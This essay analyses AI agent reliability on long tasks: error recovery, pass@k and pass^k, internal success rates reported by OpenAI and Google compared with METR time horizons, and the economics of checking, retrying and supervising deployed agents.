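Long tasks are usually said to be hard because the chances of getting each step right multiply, but a mistake causes failure only if the agent doesn't repair it. An agent that makes a mistake on 2% of steps and repairs none of them completes a 100-step task only 13% of the time, because 0.98^100 is about 0.13. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.2% of steps cause a failure, and its success rate rises to 82%. It could take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success as an agent that repairs nothing.

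A check at the end can help even more. If a programmer's tests reveal a fault, the agent can go back to it, whichever step caused it. Success then depends on whether the agent can find and fix the fault in the time it has, rather than on getting every step right the first time.

The constant-rate model can fit well whether or not agents recover from earlier mistakes, though Ord took its good fit as a sign that they recovered poorly. An agent that errs on 20% of steps and repairs nine out of ten errors has the same success curve as one that errs on 2% and repairs none. Researchers have to read transcripts of the runs to tell the two apart.

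Kwa and colleagues sorted a small sample of failures by type. A GPT-4 version from late 2023 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked in 12 of 31 failed runs, while OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because o1 failed on harder tasks, but it fits their wider impression that newer models adapt better to mistakes.

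Agents depend on feedback to correct their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues saw agents guess how to send requests to a piece of software and read its manual only after getting an error message. Without tests or another easy way to check, the agents often couldn't tell whether their answer was right. An airline agent that charges for a bag that should be free gets no error message, so it has little reason to check its work. In many of the failures that Li and colleagues examined in ThinkingBox, the agent also got no sign that it had made a mistake.

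Splitting a long task into shorter ones can reduce failures. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a long arithmetic chain as a new task, starting from the correct value, its failure rate returned to that of a short chain. In practice, someone or something has to check the halfway value first, because restarting from a wrong value would carry the error forward.

### What training does to consistency

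Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is the success rate, so this training directly targets pass@1. Its effects on pass@k and pass^k depend on which tasks improve.

Suppose training raises the success rate on one task from 30% to 90%. Pass@8 was already 94%, so it can hardly rise, while pass^8 goes from almost zero to 43%. Suppose the model also stops using an unusual approach that solved another task 5% of the time. Pass@1 on that task falls by only five points, but pass@8 falls from 34% to zero. Training can therefore improve both average success and repeatability while reducing the number of tasks the model solves at least once.

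GPT-6 Astra's results on ThinkingBox fit this pattern. Compared with GPT-5.4, it had more tasks that it always solved and more that it never solved. These results don't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, since the two models may differ in many other ways.

Two of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested can be compared more closely, because DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding with reinforcement learning. These are their average success rates in the harness used for that training.

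| | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended temperature | 23.9% | 34.4% |
| Temperature 0 | 22.3% | 19.2% |

Training added over ten points at the recommended settings, but at temperature 0 the trained model did worse than the original. Setting the temperature to 0 for more consistent results would have erased the benefit of the training. This doesn't happen to every model, as Devstral-2's score hardly changed.

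The spread between runs gives a rough idea of consistency. At the recommended settings, it implies that two runs disagreed on about 20% of tasks for Qwen3-32B and 22% for DeepSWE-preview. If all tasks had been equally hard, they would have disagreed on 36% and 45%. For both models, runs therefore disagreed about half as often as they could have at that level of average success, which gives no sign that training changed consistency separately from average success. Each spread comes from only ten runs, so a moderate change in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

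Ordinary reinforcement learning may leave some unreliability in place because many methods run the model several times on each task and learn from the differences between good and bad attempts. If the model succeeds half the time, a group of eight attempts almost always contains both, but if it succeeds 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain a failure. Li and colleagues left tasks with such high success rates out of their ThinkingBox training for this reason.

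Training could target repeatability by rewarding the model only when all eight attempts at a task succeed. The average reward would then be pass^8, so training would favour gains on tasks the model already solves most of the time. But the model would rarely earn a reward on hard tasks, so developers would probably have to combine this with ordinary training.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that developers optimise agents for reliability as well as capability. Calibration and safety have improved more than consistency, and the researchers suggest that developers deliberately trained for those two. This is a guess based on the pattern of results, because the study measured finished models and didn't train any.

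### Do larger models vary more because they have more options?

Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that larger models are often less consistent because they have more ways to solve a task. A small model with only one way to look up a booking will use it every time, while a larger one might search by name on one run and by flight number on the next.

This explains differences in the steps agents take better than differences in their results. If both searches find the booking, the agent succeeds with either one. Extra options make the outcome less consistent only when some work and others don't.

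The main rival explanation is that smaller models score well on consistency because they fail the same tasks every time. The test settings could also explain some of the difference. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models to 0, so these models ran at their defaults. As a result, some of the more capable models chose words with some randomness, while some of the older, smaller ones didn't. This probably accounts for little of the difference, since setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation in the coding experiments.

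Comparing models with similar average success removes most of the effect of tasks that a model fails every time. On *FinancialAuditBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 28% and solved 18% of tasks on all eight runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 33% but solved only 2% on all eight. Both appear from their names to be among their developers' lighter models, so small size alone doesn't make a model consistent.

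A better test of the explanation would be to sort a large model's runs on each task by approach and compare the approaches' success rates. If they all worked about equally often, having more of them could not explain why the results vary.

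## Success on work delegated inside AI companies

The tests described so far use tasks that researchers chose in advance. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published agents' success rates on work that the companies' own staff gave them. These rates are much lower than would be expected from METR's time horizons, so benchmarks may exaggerate what agents can do.

### How OpenAI judged its researchers' tasks

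In September, OpenAI reported on how its researchers used coding agents from January to July. It counted anyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have needed, without timing anyone as METR did.

The results cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could determine. If a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and the run works after the agent's fix, the outcome is clear. If the researcher asks which of two experiments to do next, there may be no way to tell whether the advice was good, and the task would not be counted. If a quarter of all tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to about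 60%.

Success rates generally rose during those months, but agents still needed a lot of help with longer tasks. In the last six months of the data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI published new figures in November for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes gives the rates for two ranges of estimated human time.

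| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had changed its method by then, so these figures don't continue the September series. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

In the same report, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, again counting only success without intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as agents failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That overstates the failures, because the 75% includes any tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in.

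### The horizons these rates imply

METR's formula can turn two success rates into a rough curve. The curve here assumes that typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of each band's limits. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 in the shorter band and 0.15 in the longer one. The odds halved as task length doubled, so the slope was 1. In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, giving a slope of about 0.66.

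The table shows the horizons from these two curves, and also from curves that share the average of the two slopes.

| Method | Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Separate slopes | 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Shared slope | 50% | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| Shared slope | 80% | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

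The 80% horizon hardly grows with separate slopes, but with a shared slope both horizons double in about 3.6 months, the doubling time METR reports for its own tasks. The same four percentages therefore support opposite conclusions about whether reliability on real work is falling behind.

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon rises slowly because agents improved more on the longer tasks. Their odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 in the two-to-four-hour band and 3.6 in the four-to-eight-hour band. If the odds in the longer band had also risen by a factor of 2.9, its success rate would have reached 30% instead of 35%, and the 80% horizon would have grown as fast as the 50% horizon. The larger gain on long tasks made the curve shallower, which lowered the estimated success rate on tasks of a few minutes, although neither band contains such tasks.

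The 80% horizon is far enough from the data that rounding the percentages to whole numbers affects the estimate. With separate slopes, it could be anywhere from about 9 to 17 minutes in March and from about 12 to 21 minutes in October. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be far better evidence about the 80% horizon than any curve through these two bands.

The October estimates of the 50% horizon are closer together, at a little over two hours. METR's best 50% horizon for public models, 27 hours, is about 12 times longer.

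### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, has made the most detailed case that this difference undermines forecasts of rapid AI progress. In September 2026, his *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* argued that AI is unlikely to improve itself in a sudden takeoff. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) then compared the OpenAI data and Google's data from the Gemini 4 Argon model card with three projections of the 80% horizon.

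| Projection | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon estimated for the matching model | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
| METR horizon estimated for the best models on September 1 | 133 times longer | 177 times longer |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times longer | 114 times longer |

*AI 2027* is a forecast in which AI systems soon surpass people at AI research. Naam puts the estimate in the middle row at 26.7 hours, so the ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the fit with separate slopes.

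Google's safety report for the same model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It found that AI was automating some components of the work but that people remained involved.

Naam also argues that the difference is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. At METR's pace, a horizon would slightly more than double in those four months. Whether OpenAI's horizon grew that much depends heavily on how one estimates the 80% level, as the March and October figures show.

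Naam thinks forecasters did their best before anyone had published data from real work, and that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. In an addendum to his essay, he discusses three objections: that he used the wrong index, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

### Estimating a horizon from a general index

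The projected METR horizons in the table are estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not measured directly. The ECI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. An analyst compares the ECI scores and measured horizons of older models, then assumes that the same relationship holds for newer ones.

Horizons grow exponentially as the index rises, so small errors in such an estimate become large ones. At METR's pace, the 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress, and the 133-fold difference is about seven doublings, or just over two years.

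METR's direct measurements suggest a smaller difference. They imply an 80% horizon of about 2.6 or 5.2 hours for the best public models, which is 13 or 26 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours that Naam takes as an 80% horizon is almost the same as METR's best 50% horizon, so the index's figure is probably too high, unless the index covers stronger models than METR's public results do.

The objection about the index therefore has some merit, but an 80% horizon of several hours on METR's tasks is still much longer than 12 minutes.

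### Matching the models

The choice of models also affects the ratio. For OpenAI, the ratio is four times as large when Naam uses the best models on September 1 as when he uses the matching model. Most of that difference comes from comparing one model's work with another model's benchmark scores, not from how well benchmark results carry over to real work.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, explains how the two can come apart. The rate at which OpenAI's ECI scores rose roughly doubled in 2024. The same thing happened to Anthropic's scores only in late 2025, but Anthropic has since caught up and now sets the pace. A figure for the best models may therefore describe Anthropic's, which OpenAI's researchers were presumably not using for most of their work.

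The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are therefore fairer, and they largely answer the objection about Anthropic. If Anthropic's models are far ahead, agents at Anthropic may well complete longer tasks, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse at work than expected from their own index scores.

Even those ratios rely on one model to represent a month of varied use. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI attributes part of its researchers' higher spending on agents to a shift towards more expensive models. Some of the rise in success between March and October could therefore come from researchers using stronger models more often.

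Anthropic hasn't published success rates by task length, an omission that Naam criticises. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The 26% is a share of the work done, weighted by human time and partly rated by Claude itself, so it doesn't give a time horizon.

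### Whose hours?

An hour may represent different amounts of work in the two sets of data, and this could explain more of the difference than the choice of index does. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project. OpenAI estimated how long its researchers' tasks would take a person, and if it assumed a colleague who already knows the code, each of its hours covers more work.

If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as contractors did on METR's own software, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. This range overlaps with the 80% horizon that METR's measurements imply, which is 2.6 to 5.2 hours.

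That doesn't prove the two data sets agree. The contractors worked on only a few problems in one organisation, and OpenAI's estimates may assume someone less familiar with the code.

Errors in OpenAI's time estimates would also flatten the curve and shorten its 80% horizon, as they do in METR's data.

### Is an intervention a failure?

Naam compares the share of benchmark runs that succeed with the share of work tasks that succeed without intervention. Nobody can step in during a benchmark run, so the agent fails or recovers by itself. At work, a researcher who sees the agent searching the wrong folder can correct it in ten seconds, and then nobody can tell whether the agent would have found the right folder a minute later.

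People also step in for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. A researcher may change their mind or may have left something out of the request. METR's tasks come with full instructions, whereas someone who gives a colleague a half-day job usually expects to answer a question or two about it.

In the September data, over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that succeeded without one would imply a total success rate of over 70%. OpenAI changed its method between the reports, so this is an illustration, not an estimate. Some of the successes with an intervention must have depended on it, so the rate comparable to a benchmark score would lie between 35% and the total.

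The share of tasks without an intervention can also rise because people are paying less attention. The Rundown AI reported that by October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average. Someone watching four agents will probably interrupt each of them less often than someone watching one. If the agents still finish their tasks, the share rises even though they are no more capable.

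An agent may do poor work even when it finishes without an intervention. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgment.

### Impossible tasks

Some of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible. An agent might be asked to reproduce a bug that was caused by a brief network fault, or to get an improvement from an idea that doesn't work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, and people have completed many of METR's tasks.

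Impossible tasks limit the success rate, as the faulty tasks in τ-bench do. If more than 20% of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Smaller shares also affect the horizon, as these October estimates with separate slopes show.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on possible tasks | 80% horizon on possible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
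| 10% | 3 h | 26 min |
| 20% | 4 h 8 min | 44 min |

Even if 20% of tasks are assumed to be impossible, the 80% horizon is less than three times as long as the original estimate, so impossible tasks can't explain a 33-fold difference by themselves. They are probably less common in some kinds of work than in others. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those tasks were impossible.

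### When people delegate different work

If researchers give better agents harder work, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Between the start and middle of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

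Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect. A three-hour task in October may still be harder for an agent than a three-hour task in March, for example because researchers have begun delegating jobs with vaguer goals. If so, the agents improved more than the rise from 23% to 46% suggests, and the difference from METR's trend is smaller than it looks.

But the choice of tasks can also raise agents' success rates. As The Rundown AI points out, researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well. OpenAI's September report showed notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs, the kind of work with the 79% success rate. Each ten-percentage-point shift in the share of tasks from serving code to monitoring raises average success by 5.4 points, even if no agent improves. It would take a shift of about 43 points to produce the whole rise in the two-to-four-hour band, so a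 changing mix is more likely to explain part of it than all of it.

Both kinds of change have probably happened, and the published averages don't show which was larger. A company could find out by giving agents from March and October the same sample of requests.

### What internal data add to benchmarks

Despite these problems, the internal data cover real tasks, with the unclear requests and half-documented code that benchmarks leave out. Kwa and colleagues rated most of METR's original tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than task length alone would predict, which supports Naam's view that horizons on tidy tasks overstate what agents can do at work. However, performance on more and less messy tasks improved at similar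 rates, which is weak evidence against his claim that performance on real work is falling further behind.

METR has since added tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America reports that one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's figures may also not reflect much of this weakness because they include only tasks with a clear outcome, so an agent's poor idea for an experiment might never count as a failure.

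The internal data also can't show whether an agent is consistent. A researcher who gets a working fix has no reason to ask for it again, so most tasks have only one outcome. When an agent fails, the researcher usually improves the request before trying again, so the second attempt isn't a repeat of the first. A 46% success rate could therefore come from agents that always succeed at 46% of tasks and never at the rest, or from agents with a 46% chance at every task.

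OpenAI or Google could measure consistency by saving a copy of the code and files when a researcher makes a request, then running the agent eight times from that copy. This would suit tasks such as repairing a broken data pipeline, where tests can check the result and nothing outside the saved copy has to change. With a few hundred such requests, they could calculate pass^k on real work and see how much of the low success rate comes from tasks that agents never complete.

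## What the gap implies for running agents without supervision

Many people take agents' low consistency scores as a reason to keep humans checking their work. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. An agent needs high reliability to work without supervision.
2. Agents score low on strict measures such as pass^k, and those scores rise more slowly than average success.
3. Agents should therefore not run unchecked yet.

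*Pass@k vs Pass^k* argues that a support agent that fails every third request isn't ready for production. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* concludes that companies can't delegate even moderately complex work to AI without costly checking.

### Low scores and slow growth

Strict scores are certainly low, but the claim that they rise more slowly than average scores has much less support. The arithmetic of pass^k and METR's choice of curve can explain most of the apparent lag. The conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because a company deciding whether to check an agent's work this month needs to know how often the agent fails now.

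A low pass^k can reflect a low average success rate as well as inconsistency. *AI's Reliability Gap* lists ten benchmarks as evidence that agents are unreliable, but gives pass^k for only three. On one of those three, the banking part of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 averages about 37% and has a pass^4 of about 21%. Perfect consistency would raise its pass^4 only to about 37%, which is still too low for a bank to let the agent work alone.

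On TaxBench, a test of tax work, the essay reports an average of about 78% and a pass^5 of about 29% for GPT-5.5 Pro. Raising 78% to the fifth power also gives 29%, the lowest pass^5 possible with that average. Either every tax task was equally hard for the model, which is unlikely, or someone calculated the figure from the average instead of from repeated runs.

### When a check is worth its cost

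How reliable an agent has to be depends on what its failures cost. Suppose it succeeds on a share p of requests of a certain kind, a failure that nobody catches costs L, and a check costs c. Without a check, the company loses (1 − p) × L per request on average. A check that catches every failure saves that amount, so the company should skip the check when

(1 − p) × L < c

If a clerk who earns $30 an hour needs four minutes to review a booking, the check costs $2.

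| Agent's success rate | Skip a $2 check if an uncaught failure costs less than |
|---|---|
| 80% | $10 |
| 95% | $40 |
| 99% | $200 |
| 99.9% | $2,000 |

An agent that gets 95% of bookings right could work without supervision if a mistake means refunding a $35 bag fee, but not if it means missing a $400 flight.

L has to be the average cost of a failure, which can be very different from the typical cost. Suppose an agent fails on five requests in a thousand, and four of those failures cost $10 each while the fifth costs $10,000. The average failure costs about $2,000, so unchecked failures cost about $10 per request and the $2 check is well worth paying for. Using the typical cost of $10 would put the loss at five cents per request and wrongly suggest skipping the check.

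L should also include what customers lose and any legal costs. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

Real checks miss some failures, and putting right the ones they catch costs money too. If the check catches a share d of failures and each correction costs r, the company should skip it when

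d × (1 − p) × (L − r) < c

If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a $2 check on every run that catches 70% of failures is worthwhile only if an uncaught failure costs more than about $62, assuming each correction costs $5. If the check caught every failure and corrections were free, the threshold would be $40.

A company can also decide not to use the agent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the choice between doing the work oneself, delegating it with checks, and delegating it without checks. In the invented examples below, an agent run costs 50 cents, a check costs $2, and a person can do or redo the job without error for $20.

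| Success rate | Loss per uncaught failure | Failures the check catches | Agent, unchecked | Agent, checked | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $100 | All | $1.50 | $2.70 | $20 |
| 90% | $100 | All | $10.50 | $4.50 | $20 |
| 90% | $1,000 | 80% | $100.50 | $24.10 | $20 |

The best choice is different in each row. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* shows that it can change abruptly with a small change in ability. With a $100 loss and a perfect check, every request should be checked if the agent's success rate is 97.4%, but none should be if it is 97.6%. The choice matters little near that point because the two policies differ by only a few cents per request.

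The rule also assumes that the company cares only about average losses, which is reasonable for bag fees but not for failures that could bankrupt the company or kill someone.

### What consistency adds to the average

When an agent handles a stream of varied requests, the expected number of failures depends on its average success rate, not on its pass^k. Suppose an airline gets 1,000 requests a day, divided equally among ten kinds. Agent F always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, while agent G succeeds on 90% of requests of every kind. Each agent fails about 100 customers a day.

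If an agent has a 70% success rate and each customer makes one request, 30% of customers need human help. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* suggests that such an agent might leave more than half of customers needing help, but that would be true only if each customer made several requests.

Consistency affects what the airline can do about the failures. If the airline tests each agent once on each of the ten kinds of request before launch, agent F will fail one test. The airline can send that kind of request to its staff, and F will handle the other 900 requests a day without a mistake. Agent G has a 35% chance of passing all ten tests. If it fails one and the airline sends that kind of request to staff, G will still fail 90 of the other 900 requests a day.

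The remedy for F works only if software can recognise the difficult requests before the agent acts. A booking system can easily pick out customers who want to pay with two cards, but not those who will change their minds halfway through.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of 140 people that VentureBeat ran in August 2026 about AI agents in their organisations. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% said that an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Inconsistency could explain part of this, because an agent with a 95% success rate has a 66% chance of passing eight test runs in a row. The tests could also have left out the kinds of requests that caused the failures, and the survey doesn't separate the two causes.

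Inconsistency can also do harm that the average doesn't show. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline that refunds one customer and refuses another in the same position risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. Customers may also learn to exploit the inconsistency. If an agent wrongly grants a forbidden refund 10% of the time, a customer who asks in five separate chats has a 41% chance of getting it.

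### Retries and voting

Running the agent again can reduce inconsistent failures. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each try at any task, and a perfect checker detects each failure so the agent can try again. With up to three tries, its success rate equals its pass@3, which is 99.2%.

Without a checker, a company could run the agent three times and take the majority answer. If each run independently has an 80% chance of success, at least two of the three succeed 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Assuming wrong answers agree with each other, voting helps only if the agent is right more than half the time. An agent with a 40% success rate would fall to 35.2%.

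These figures also depend on how the agent's successes are spread across tasks. The three agents below all average 80%.

| Success rates | pass^3 | Up to three tries with a perfect checker | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 51% | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the rest | 61% | 96.8% | 82.4% |
| 100% on four-fifths, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The agent with the lowest pass^3 gains the most from retries, so a company that can check results very reliably might even prefer that agent. The most consistent agent gains nothing from retries because it makes the same mistake every time.

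Real agents misread some rules on every run, so the first row is too optimistic for them. Runs can also fail together for reasons outside the model. If the airline's database is down, three attempts made in the same minute will probably all fail. A second copy of the model used as a checker may also misread the same rule and approve the mistake.

A weak checker removes most of the benefit of retries. If the checker accepts all correct work but also half of the wrong work, each try by the 80% agent has an 80% chance of producing correct work, a 10% chance of producing wrong work that the checker accepts, and a 10% chance of producing wrong work that it rejects. The success rate is 88.8% after three tries, and more tries would not raise it above 88.9%. On ThinkingBox, a checker that looked only for error messages would be even weaker.

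In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, Cotra asks about an agent that is reliable enough for shopping but slow and expensive because it triple-checks everything. Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers, replies that such an agent would be very convincing, but that nothing so far suggests more computing power alone can solve reliability. The arithmetic partly supports his doubt, since more computing power allows more attempts, but they help much less if the agent can't tell good work from bad.

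Retries also require that failed attempts do no lasting damage. An agent can rewrite a faulty program many times, but it can't take back an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million tool uses by agents built on its models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, if irreversible actions were spread at random, about 55% of runs with 100 tool uses would include at least one. A company can avoid this problem by having the agent work on a copy of the database, or only propose an action, until the checking or voting is finished.

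### Jobs made of several tasks

Small failure rates matter more when one job depends on several tasks. If ten tasks must all succeed and nothing repairs a mistake, an agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each completes the job only 11% of the time. At 95% the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%.

Checking the work between tasks makes an agent much more likely to finish a long job. With a perfect checker and up to three tries at each task, the 80% agent would complete the ten-task job 92% of the time. The agent has to retry a failed task before starting the next one, because later work may build on the error.

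The calculation assumes that success on one task is independent of success on the next. If the airline runs the same ten-task job every night, made up only of tasks that agent F can do, F succeeds every night. Agent G, with its 90% chance on each task, succeeds on 35% of nights, even though the two agents fail equally often on the stream of customer requests. Pass^k is also useful for a single task that is repeated regularly. An agent with a 95% chance of producing a correct monthly report has a 54% chance of completing a year without an error.

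### Reliability thresholds

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents acting alone need higher reliability than tools whose output a person reviews. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, they write, but unacceptable when its actions take effect without review. They suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a closed trial.

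Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* calls 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable for automated work, but that is too strict as a general rule. If checking each result costs $2, a 90% success rate is good enough without checks whenever an uncaught failure costs less than $20. That probably covers sorting newsletters or tagging photographs.

Aviation and industrial safety use far stricter limits. The table also gives the number of trials a system must complete without failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets each limit.

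| Limit | Highest failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| METR author's minimum for critical work that is hard to verify | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| Lower end of the Princeton range for unsupervised high-stakes work | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Strictest industrial safety level (SIL 4), as Rabanser and colleagues give it | 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| US aviation target | 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | about 3 billion hours |

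The aviation target covers only catastrophic failures. Aviation regulators sort failures by severity, from minor to catastrophic, and allow less severe ones to happen more often. Under the break-even rule, too, the acceptable failure rate falls as the loss rises. A company copying aviation would therefore set a stricter limit for deleting a customer database than for misspelling a name.

Rabanser and colleagues also explain why such thresholds don't transfer directly to agents. Engineers define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For agents, it's often unclear what counts as a failure, for example when an agent reaches the right result in an unsafe way. Nobody can list all the requests, websites and tools that a general agent will meet, and these conditions drift as software, data and users change. These problems are smaller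 for an agent with a narrow job, such as changing seat assignments, so thresholds may be workable there first.

### How companies limit deployed agents

Companies often rely on limiting the damage an agent can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers of 86 agents in use or on trial with real users. They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of those who described how they evaluate agents, 74% relied on people to judge the results.

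In the interviews, one company's agent can investigate faults in live systems and write reports for engineers, but it can't change the systems. Other agents work in a closed copy, and their changes must pass automatic checks before going live. About half of the surveyed agents serve the company's own staff, where mistakes do less harm and experts are at hand. These measures reduce the harm from failures but not how often they happen. Narayanan similarly thinks that where agents work well depends largely on how much harm their errors do. He considers a research tool that writes a report more useful than a shopping agent because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

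*AI's Reliability Gap* cites the ten-step figure as a sign that companies don't trust agents to work alone, which is partly right. Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately limit what agents can do to keep control of them, and that reliability was the teams' main difficulty. But many of the agents follow fixed procedures that need few steps anyway. The sample also came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the models are now more than a year old.

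Anthropic found that by early 2026, 80% of tool uses came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic used its own model to make these classifications, and the model had no data on any checks that customers carried out later. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). If failures on complex tasks also tend to be more serious, those tasks should have more human involvement under the break-even rule, though approving every step of a long task may be impractical.

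Surveys from later in 2026 suggest that most companies remain cautious.

- According to Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology professionals found that most organisations still limit agents' autonomy.
- PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not carry out actions.
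- In the August survey that Plumb reports, 32% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents already let some low-risk ones change live systems on automated tests alone. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.
- EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* describes a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders. In it, 41% said agents could make or approve important decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

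The jump from 20% to 42% in a month probably overstates the real change, because different self-selected people answered each time. But the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among respondents with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%. The EY figures are the most worrying of these because they suggest that many organisations have given agents authority without a reliable way to notice when the agents misuse it.

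### People make mistakes too

An agent that replaces a clerk doesn't have to be perfect, because clerks also make mistakes. If clerks get 97% of bookings right and the agent gets 96%, replacing them adds one failure per hundred bookings. At $50 per failure, the extra failures cost an average of 50 cents a booking, which is probably much less than the clerk's time costs.

Few companies seem to know their own figures. Pan and colleagues found that only 39% of teams had compared their agents with existing software or with people, and 26% said they had no meaningful baseline. METR's human data are also a poor guide to ordinary work, because many of the failures were due to things like boredom.

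Nobody seems to have published a human pass^k for any of the main agent tests. METR has several people try a task, which shows how people differ but not whether the same person would succeed again. Repeat success is hard to measure in people because, unlike agents, they remember earlier attempts. Researchers would have to disguise the repeats, for example by giving clerks the same booking problem months apart under different names. As a rough guide, if people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, as METR assumed for one of its curves, their pass^8 on those tasks would be between 92% and 96%.

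An agent might still pose more risk than a person with the same error rate. A clerk who misunderstands a baggage rule may get 50 bookings wrong before a colleague notices. An agent with the same misunderstanding could get thousands wrong in that time, and every copy of it would make the same mistake.

Human fallibility also weakens the case for human supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents wear down the people who supervise them. They describe "approval fatigue", where people who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. They also cite research showing that people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it's wrong, and that skills fade with disuse.

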